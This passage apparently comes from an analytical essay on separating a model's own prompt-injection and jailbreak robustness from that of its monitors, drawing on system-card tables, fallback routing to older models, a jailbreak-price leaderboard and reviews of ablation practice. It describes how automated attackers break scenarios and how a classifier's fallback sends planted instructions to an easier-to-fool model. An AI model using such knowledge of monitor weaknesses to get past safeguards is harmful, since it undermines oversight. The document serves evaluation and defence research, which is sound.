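In the September card, probes cut successful coding attacks on Opus 5 by a stronger version of Shade from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios. An evaluator could truthfully report either that the probes stopped four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded or that they protected no scenario. The first result matters more if the attacker is likely to be noticed or to give up, and the second if the attacker can keep trying in private.

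Successful attempts can fall while the number of broken scenarios rises. With probes on, fewer attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 in computer use, but 8 scenarios broke instead of 7. The same happened with Mythos 5 in coding, where 11 scenarios broke instead of 8. One lucky attempt is enough to break a scenario, so these small counts vary a good deal between runs, and the probes probably didn't create new weaknesses.

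Comparing a share of attempts with a share of environments could be very misleading. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives Claude Mythos Preview a browser rate of 0.68% without safeguards, or 1 of 148, which looks like a count of environments. Mythos 5's 29.7% is a share of attempts, and its share of environments is 55%. Even comparing 0.68% with 55% wouldn't be fair, because the number of environments changed between the cards, and the attacks may have changed too.

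### How much of a model's gain survives a better attacker

The July table shows Opus 5 as about twelve times as robust as Opus 4.8 in coding, but the test favors the newer model. Gray Swan trained that version of Shade on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. The replayed jailbreak prompts in the layered-safeguards study create the same bias.

For the September card, Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 scenarios. The table gives the share of successful attempts for each attacker, again for models that reason before answering.

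| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5 under the earlier attacker but slightly less robust under the stronger one. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, since it optimizes directly on the scenarios and real attackers don't know their target so well. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but it doesn't make the low rates more trustworthy, since they came from the same scenarios and a less capable attacker.

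The probes also change the ranking. Under the stronger attacker, Sonnet 5 is by far the most robust model without probes, but Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate with them. The probes stop 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on Opus 5 but only 19% of those on Sonnet 5, which reduces Sonnet 5's advantage over Opus 5 from 71 percentage points to 2.5.

Two explanations seem plausible. The few attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be the subtle ones that probes also miss. Or the probes may differ between models, as they would if they read the model's internal state like the probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Either way, nobody could have predicted Sonnet 5's rate with probes from its rate without probes and their effect on Opus 5.

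### When a weaker model answers

Fable's cyber and biology classifiers can pass a request to an older model. Anthropic's prompt-injection tests first included this handoff in the September card, so the Fable results in the "no probes" column were still measured with one kind of monitor running.

Among requests that got a valid response in the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of those sent to Fable 5 and 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1. The scores in those two rows therefore mostly reflect Opus 4.8's behavior.

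Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. In July, with no fallback, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded on 0.45% of attempts. In September, with the fallback, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded on 9.70%, about twenty times as often. Sonnet 5 is a control because none of its requests went to another model. Its rate was 0.3% both times, so the attacker and scenarios seem to have stayed the same, and the fallback probably caused nearly all of the difference. Attacks on Opus 4.8, tested under its own name, had succeeded on 7.03% of attempts.

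The cyber classifier made a negative marginal contribution to safety from prompt injection in this test. It is meant to stop users from using the model for hacking. Attacks on coding agents often resemble hacking, so the classifier flags the request and sends it, along with the planted instruction, to a model that is easier to fool. Refusing flagged requests instead would have prevented most of these successful attacks, but it would also have stopped the user's work. Anthropic writes that it is working on how its classifiers interact.

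A safety gain on one measure can come with a loss on another. The cyber classifier exists because of a different danger, which these tests don't measure, so the results don't show that Fable 5 would be safer overall without it.

Anthropic's June card reported agentic-safety results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5", which was reasonable insofar as the two share the same weights. But the tested system had no fallback and the public one did, so the card attributed to Fable 5 a robustness that its users mostly didn't get in coding.

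In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests directly, and none of the attacks succeeded. With the stronger attacker, it answered 2,826, again with no successful attacks, while Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests and must have failed on nearly nine in ten of those. Fable 5.1's results may overstate its own robustness, because the classifier determined which requests it received, and the attacks that got through may also have been easier to resist. Running the same attacks on Mythos 5.1 without routing would test this, but the September card doesn't report that measurement.

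The 30-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under the stronger attacker is hard to attribute for the same reason. Anthropic attributes it almost entirely to the fallback. Fable 5.1's classifiers were designed to raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, so part of the improvement in prompt-injection safety might come from a monitor that intervenes less often. Checking this would require Fable 5's fallback rate under the stronger attacker, which the card does not include.

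The weaker fallback model can't fully explain the 90.93% attack success rate for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 under the earlier attacker. If that share was no higher under the stronger attacker, attacks on Opus 5 itself must have succeeded at least 79% of the time, even if every attack answered by Opus 4.8 succeeded.

### Fallback in the other settings

In the September browser test, which used a new set of 110 environments, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without auto mode. Older models had taken over in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successes. The success rate was roughly 12% after a fallback and 0.9% otherwise. Nearly all of the 21 involved Opus 4.8, and only one involved Opus 5, which takes over when the biology classifier triggers. This suggests that the choice of fallback matters at least as much as how often the system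 uses one, although the classifiers that trigger the two fallbacks also flag different material.

Anthropic concludes from a separate benchmark of recorded attacks, run by Gray Swan, that fallbacks do not reduce robustness. Attacks succeeded 0.06% of the time after a fallback (one success) and 0.07% otherwise (four successes). With so few successes, the fallback could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to seven times as vulnerable as Fable 5.1. The same comparison for Fable 5, 1.13% after a fallback and 1.43% otherwise, better supports Anthropic's conclusion.

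paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that every successful break in the card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. This is true of Fable 5.1 in coding. In the browser test 8 of 29 successes were Fable 5.1's own, as were four of the five on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Routing also reduces the system's ability. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, the difference between their scores on an ordinary test measures how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. When Fable 5 returned in July, some users mistook the same effect for a worse model.

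Falling back to older models also affects tests of the model's conduct. In Anthropic's automated audits, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic reports a similar result in its card for Opus 5, but argues that the combined system is still safer because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, is less capable of doing harm. This is plausible for help with a cyberattack, where a weaker model's answer is worth less to the attacker. The argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because a model needs very little skill to follow an injected instruction such as forwarding someone's private messages.

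### One name for several systems

A score for "Fable 5" needs a date because Anthropic kept changing the safeguards around the model. At launch in June, one safeguard was meant to limit help with developing frontier AI without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz) reports that Anthropic replaced it within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked one jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

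All three were changes to the monitor. Tests in June and late August might find quite different refusal and attack success rates, and it would be a mistake to credit or blame the model for the differences.

The same name can also refer to different configurations within a single card. In the September card's tests of malicious use, "Fable 5.1" can mean the model with the claude.ai system prompt and no blocking classifiers. In the prompt-injection tests, it means the model with classifiers and fallbacks. The card includes the configuration each time, but a table copied from it would omit that explanation.

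A model's score can change from one system card to the next even when its name and safeguards stay the same. Without the production safeguards, Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious coding requests in the July card and 83.6% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates in its evaluations. Comparing an old model's figure from one card with a new model's figure from the next could therefore show a change of about 5 points that was due to the updated evaluations.

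### Comparing one company with another

Gray Swan's benchmark is also where the cards mainly compare Claude with other companies' models. The July version has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, drawn from a public competition and chosen because they worked on several models. The figures below are the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Company | Success within 15 attempts |
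|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their public endpoints, which Anthropic notes may include safeguards. The comparison is therefore between Anthropic's policies alone and other companies' policies plus any monitors on their endpoints.

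If the hidden safeguards help, the mismatch favors the rivals, so the gap between the bare models is even wider than the table suggests and the tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a conservative estimate. It is usually sensible to assume that safeguards help, but the public version of Fable 5 did much worse in coding than the same model without the routing. If OpenAI's endpoint also sends some requests to a weaker model, Sol's 20% could partly reflect that model's performance.

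A separate problem is that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because contestants wrote attacks for them. According to the July card, Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of these models, so its score isn't comparable. In September, Anthropic reported only models that had not been targets. This is the better policy, though a model that closely resembles a target could still be at a disadvantage.

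By then the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the Claude models were running with their standard classifiers and fallbacks. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 went from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two versions of the benchmark. That rise came from the new attacks, the fallbacks or both, but the published figures don't show which.

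The differences between companies are much larger than this, so Claude's lead on these attacks is probably real. The cause of the lead is less clear, because the benchmark gives only one number for each OpenAI and Google model, with no separate result for safeguards off. It can't show whether OpenAI's model resists planted instructions poorly or resists them fairly well but has no monitor to help. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber classifiers, but that test concerned a different risk.

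A fair comparison of policies would require every company to give the tester access with safeguards off, which is becoming harder to get. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to keep its blocking classifiers on as a security measure, because its models have become more capable. The reason is understandable, but outsiders will increasingly measure the model and its safeguards together, and figures for the model alone will have to come from the developer.

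### A leaderboard of whole systems

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, by contrast tests only what the public can reach. An earlier section described how its leaderboard prices an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the first results, from July. The researchers ran several hundred thousand prompts against four systems, using the same toolkit of known jailbreak techniques on each. They looked for a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

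| System | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | none found; probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found; probably above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI counts refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning all as safeguards, so the price reflects their combined effect. Grok 4.5's price of $58 could result from a model that complies easily, weak filters, or practically no filters. The results also don't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong for the same reason. When Fable 5's classifiers send a chemistry question to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 refuses it, the refusal presumably counts in Fable 5's favor.

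This is the right thing to measure for FAR.AI's purpose, because someone looking for help with a weapon will try whichever system is easiest to break. The identical conditions also fix a weakness of system cards. FAR.AI complains that each company has tended to describe its safeguards in its own terms and compare a model mainly with its predecessor.

FAR.AI's headline prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The two lower bounds are also limited by how much the researchers spent, so they can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

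Such results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI published its results on July 29, and about a week later, news came that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by 85%. The cut was meant to reduce false alarms and may not have weakened security at all. But the system that resisted FAR.AI's biology prompts in July had a stricter monitor than the one the public has used since, and a description of Fable 5's weights alone would not distinguish the two systems.

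## What reviews of published safety comparisons find

Most of the comparisons so far have left out at least one combination of policy and monitor, such as the older model with the newer classifier or the shield-trained policy without its shield. Researchers were complaining about such gaps long before chatbots, and some have recently reviewed the published literature to see how common these faults are.

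### How ablation became an expected part of a paper

The computer scientist Allen Newell borrowed the term "ablation" from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. An ablation removes one part of a system and tests the rest, which can show engineers how much that part contributes, something they can't learn just from having designed it. The method works only if the system still runs without the part. An evaluator can remove a monitor because the policy can act without it. Removing the policy leaves nothing to test, so an evaluator who wants to know what a new policy adds has to replace it with another, usually its predecessor.

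*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) recounts that when Paul Cohen and Adele Howe addressed the AI community in 1988, it rarely published performance evaluations. A 2009 review of research on search engines found that papers kept beating the same weak baselines, and that their improvements added up to very little.

Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers often propose many changes at once without testing them separately. Sometimes one change produces the whole gain, but readers believe that all of them are needed. In their best example, other researchers retuned several language-modelling systems and found that the published gains came from better tuning, not from the new designs. With equal tuning, a standard design that had hardly changed since 1997 outperformed the new ones.

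"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" partly blames incentives for papers' failure to identify what produced their gains, since a paper with three new ideas looks like more work than a paper with one. It advises reviewers to prefer a paper that reports one working idea and two failed ones over a paper that combines all three for the same improvement and includes no ablations. It argues from examples and doesn't count how many papers have this fault. It also concedes that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

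### Ablations in recent papers

Abramovich and Chechik (2025) provide better numbers in *AblationBench*. They collected about 22,800 papers submitted from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Nearly half had at least one review that mentioned ablations. They used a language model to sort the reviews and found 5,960 papers, about a quarter of the total, for which a reviewer had asked for a specific missing ablation. They checked 50 of these, and in 41 cases the authors had accepted the request and added the experiment.

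Ablation is therefore an established norm in machine learning, and reviewers enforce it. Many researchers still submit papers without the tests a reviewer wants. The figures cover submissions of all kinds, so they don't measure how often published safety papers omit a needed test.

A paper that includes an ablation may not include the right one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against testing each component with only one random seed and one setting, because a component that helps on average can do harm in rare, difficult cases. It adds that an ablation doesn't show that the components are independent. If they overlap, removing one at a time doesn't credit any of them with the gain they share.

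*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) is unusually careful about attribution. It tested two families of defense on a simple target, separately and together, and notes that measuring interactions among more families would require testing every combination. In its set of attacks, a model's safety training blocked no measurable share beyond what text-matching rules already blocked. The paper limits this finding to those attacks and doesn't conclude that the training is weak. However, most of its targets were simple programs that repeat the prompt, so its figures can't be applied to real chatbots.

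### What reviewers find in language-model safety research

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half concerned the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for security work. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine faults. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults that the reviewers found or thought likely.

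The most common fault, found in 53 papers (73.6%), was that the authors didn't identify the model precisely enough for anyone else to use the same one. None of them mentioned the problem. This matters for attribution because readers can't check whether a baseline is matched without knowing which policy the researchers tested.

Evertz and colleagues measured how much the missing detail can matter. They gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential and ran 1,000 attacks on each version. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. If a researcher had tested the later version alone and the earlier version with a monitor that did nothing, the monitor would have seemed to cut successful attacks by 71%. On CodeLlama, an open model, attacks succeeded 15% of the time with one software package and 58% with another, although both ran the model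 at the same nominal numerical precision.

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on one model with several reasonable settings, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced the rate from 77% to 71%. It would be hard to distinguish a defense with a real 6-point effect from this change in settings.

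One review compared two popular automated graders on more than five million answers. The attack success rates they reported differed by as much as 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, even though all the models were variants of the same one. The review also says that few defense papers properly report the trade-off between stopping attacks and refusing harmless requests.

Both reviews find that researchers document and match their tests poorly. But Beyer and colleagues' position paper draws on selected examples, and the nine faults in the other review don't include a missing ablation or an unfair baseline. Neither review gives a figure for how often papers credit a policy with safety gains that came from the monitor.

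### Three faults in safe reinforcement learning

Hamilton and colleagues come closest to such a finding. When they reran published safe-learning studies and corrected three faults, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. The safe agents had easier starts, the baselines had to learn to recover from crashes, and only one side had been tuned.

Restricting the starting states can be justified, since a shield can protect only a system that begins where a rescue is still possible, but the baseline then needs the same restriction. Letting the simulation continue after a crash wastes some of the baseline's training on situations that the shielded agent never meets. Hamilton and colleagues would end the run at a crash but let it continue after a recoverable mistake, such as breaking a speed limit.

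The researchers' charge is serious but has little published support. They don't name the studies, say how many they reran, or include results from before or after the corrections, so readers can't tell which fault affected the results most or whether the studies were typical of the field. The charge is best treated as testimony from people who know the methods well.

Of Hamilton and colleagues' three criticisms, the one about tuning has the most support from other sources. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites research showing that coding details account for a substantial part of the apparent gains in one major family of algorithms. It recommends giving every method a comparable opportunity to perform well, though not necessarily identical settings. The 2018 language-modelling example shows the same fault in another field. The evidence for the other two criticisms comes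 mainly from Hamilton and colleagues themselves.

According to the textbook, even a carefully matched experiment can use too weak a baseline. A method designed for safety should have fewer violations than a learning algorithm with no safety objective, so showing that it does proves little. A stronger comparison would include constrained training methods, a shield and a simple rule-based controller. If a shielded agent is no safer than an agent trained with a constraint, the shield may be unnecessary for that task.

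### Guardrails scored on security, cost and usefulness

Wang and colleagues' 2025 review of jailbreak guardrails found a similar lack of common standards. Research teams had mostly developed guardrails separately, often for one kind of attack. They usually reported how many attacks a guardrail stopped, but frequently overlooked the delay it added, the computing power it used and the harmless requests it blocked.

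The review proposes measuring security, efficiency and usefulness together, and tests 13 versions of existing guardrails this way. Each version protected the same model, Llama-3-8B, against nine kinds of attack. The table shows some of the average results.

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that passed the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 22.7% | 70.4% |
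| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% |
| GuardReasoner, checking answers | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Reporting both the share of attacks that get past the guardrail and the share that succeed is an improvement. Prompt Guard let through 59.7% of attacks, but only 16.3% succeeded, so the model itself must have resisted nearly three quarters of those that got through. A paper that reported only the 16.3% would have credited the guardrail with the model's resistance.

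The second column has its own attribution problem. For a guardrail that checks prompts, it counts every attack the guardrail allows. For one that checks answers, it counts only the harmful answers the guardrail misses, which leaves out attacks that the model refuses. Moving Llama Guard from prompts to answers hardly changes the share of attacks that succeed, even though its measured failure rate falls from 70.4% to 22.5%.

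This affects the review's overall ranking, which averages five measures, including both columns. Llama Guard ranks second of the 13 when used to check answers, although it lowered attack success by only 1.2 points from the bare model's 23.7%. The share of harmful answers caught would be a better measure for answer checks. Based on the table, that share is about 5% for Llama Guard and 41% for GuardReasoner, though some of the attacks adapted to each system and so didn't produce identical answers.

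The equal weights are also arbitrary. Prompt Guard ranks first overall because it is fast and needs little memory, but seven other guardrail versions allowed fewer successful attacks. GuardReasoner allowed the fewest when it checked prompts, but it caused long delays and used a lot of memory. One version of another guardrail, SelfDefend, blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The separate scores are more useful to developers than the average, because a delay that would ruin a chat service may be acceptable in a laboratory tool.

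### Results from before and after mitigation

Company reports also have gaps. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents the case for publishing two kinds of results, as made by FAR.AI, the group behind the jailbreak-price leaderboard. A *pre-mitigation* test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it never refused. A *post-mitigation* test measures how well the finished system refuses, with both its safety training and any filters in place.

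They argue that each result can mislead without the other. A model with dangerous knowledge and strong refusals may be safe to offer as a hosted service, but the developer shouldn't release its weights and needs to protect them from theft. A model that complies readily but knows nothing dangerous may be safe to release now, though its weak refusals are a reason for concern about its successors.

In one chemistry example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed similar knowledge, each answering 70% to 75% of questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with about half of 39 openly dangerous requests, while o1 complied with no more than 15%. A report on knowledge alone would have missed that difference. Thirty-nine requests are enough to distinguish 50% from 15%, but far too few to rank o1 against the two other models that complied 10% to 15% of the time.

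*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, lists what developers had published. The table combines that list with details from the longer paper.

| Developer and model | Before mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | Not yet; report promised | Not yet; report promised |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on "low-refusal" versions without a clear definition | No |
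| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons risks, version unclear | One sentence on weapons risks, version unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic results only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No |

The table describes early 2025 and is out of date for at least Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards give prompt-injection results with and without safeguards, as the previous section showed. Bowen and colleagues also found that independent testers nearly always worked with the finished system. Since then, outside testers have had wider access in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra and narrower access at Anthropic, as earlier sections described.

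Bowen and colleagues also hoped that regulation would help. The second draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers would have required a comparison of risk with and without mitigations, but a draft doesn't establish what companies must do today.

Publishing both results would be a clear improvement, but it wouldn't be enough to divide the credit. One test measures knowledge and the other measures refusal, so a reader can't subtract one result from the other. The "after" result also combines the effects of safety training and filters. To separate them, the developer would have to test the safety-trained model without its filters. The 2026 cards report this kind of test for prompt injection, which makes them more useful in that respect than the pair of results FAR.AI asked for.

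### Cost, hazard and what users meet

The most practical objection is the computing time required. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Position*, a paper on benchmarks in reinforcement learning, that rigorous comparisons often need a prohibitive amount of it. Attacks on language models can be just as demanding. One widely used attack runs the model 256,000 times for each harmful prompt, according to Beyer and colleagues' figures. With 100 prompts, testing two policies, each with and without the monitor, would take about 100 million runs, and testing every combination of seven safeguards would take 3.3 billion.

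Waiting for ablations can also delay valuable results. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a breakthrough image recognition paper that combined several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the result was so large and the experiments so expensive that waiting was perhaps not worth it. They still think ablations would take only a few extra days of work for most papers.

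Cost is a convincing reason not to test every combination of many parts, but a much weaker reason not to run the four tests that separate a policy's effect from its monitor's. Testing the effect of one training step requires training another model, which can be very expensive. The four tests don't require this, because the monitor can be switched off and the developer normally still has the old policy. Measuring false refusals costs even less, since each harmless prompt needs only one answer.

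A second objection is that publishing the results of tests run without safeguards may be dangerous. Criminals could use an exact score to learn which model is worth stealing or which kind of attack is realistic. A company may also have to create a version of the model that never refuses for the test, and that version would be worth stealing too. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish only whether a model crossed a stated danger threshold and give the details in confidence to a government institute, which would publish a summary. They also suggest strict access controls for the version that never refuses.

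This seems a reasonable compromise for weapons knowledge. For attribution, though, the most useful missing figure is usually how often the ordinary safety-trained model fails without its monitor. Measuring this doesn't require a version that never refuses, and publishing the failure rate without the prompts gives an attacker little practical help. Reporting only whether a model meets a threshold wouldn't be enough, because two models on the same side of it can have very different failure rates.

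The third objection is that users only interact with the whole system. Bowen and colleagues discuss a version of it based on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In this version, once a company shows that its finished product reliably refuses harmful requests, the safety case is complete and further tests add nothing. They reply that tests should also guide future decisions and help the company prepare for when someone gets around the safeguards.

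Testing only the product is enough unless the claim is about the new model. Gringras notes that most safety benchmarks test a bare model, although many people use models inside a scaffold, so results for the whole system are often missing.

### The smallest useful set of results

A reader needs six things to attribute a gain to a policy or a monitor. None of these authors proposes all six, but nearly every item comes from a norm that at least one of them recommends.

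| What to report | Why the reader needs it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates for the old and new policies, each with the monitor off and on | Shows what each change adds and how far they overlap | Removing a component is established practice; reporting all four rates is a proposal |
| False refusal rates for the same four systems | Shows whether a system became safer by refusing more | Proposal, followed by some papers |
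| Exact versions of the model and monitor, with the threshold, fallback and test date | Shows that nothing else changed | Proposal; most of the 72 reviewed papers didn't identify the model precisely |
| Attack effort, starting conditions and tuning for each system | Shows that the comparison was fair | Standard advice in reinforcement learning, but often not followed; a proposal for language models |
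| Numbers of tests, failures and independent training runs | Shows whether the difference could be luck | Repeated runs are standard advice in reinforcement learning; uncertainty is rarely reported in language-model safety |
| A sample of graded answers from each system, checked by people | Shows whether the grader favoured one system | Proposal, followed by some papers |

Some of the sample sizes given with these norms are too small for detecting small effects. Hamilton and colleagues cite a minimum of five random seeds, but even ten gave unstable averages in their own docking experiment. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 answers by hand, which would reveal a badly biased grader but not an error of 2 or 3 points.

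Gringras also recommends registering a plan before the data come in, and writes that this is almost unknown in AI safety evaluation. Preregistration makes a result more trustworthy, but a reader can work out what produced a safety gain without it.

A developer who has compared only the old policy alone with the new policy behind a monitor, and can run only one more test, should usually test the old policy behind that monitor. If the developer plans to release the weights, that test should usually be of the new policy without the monitor.
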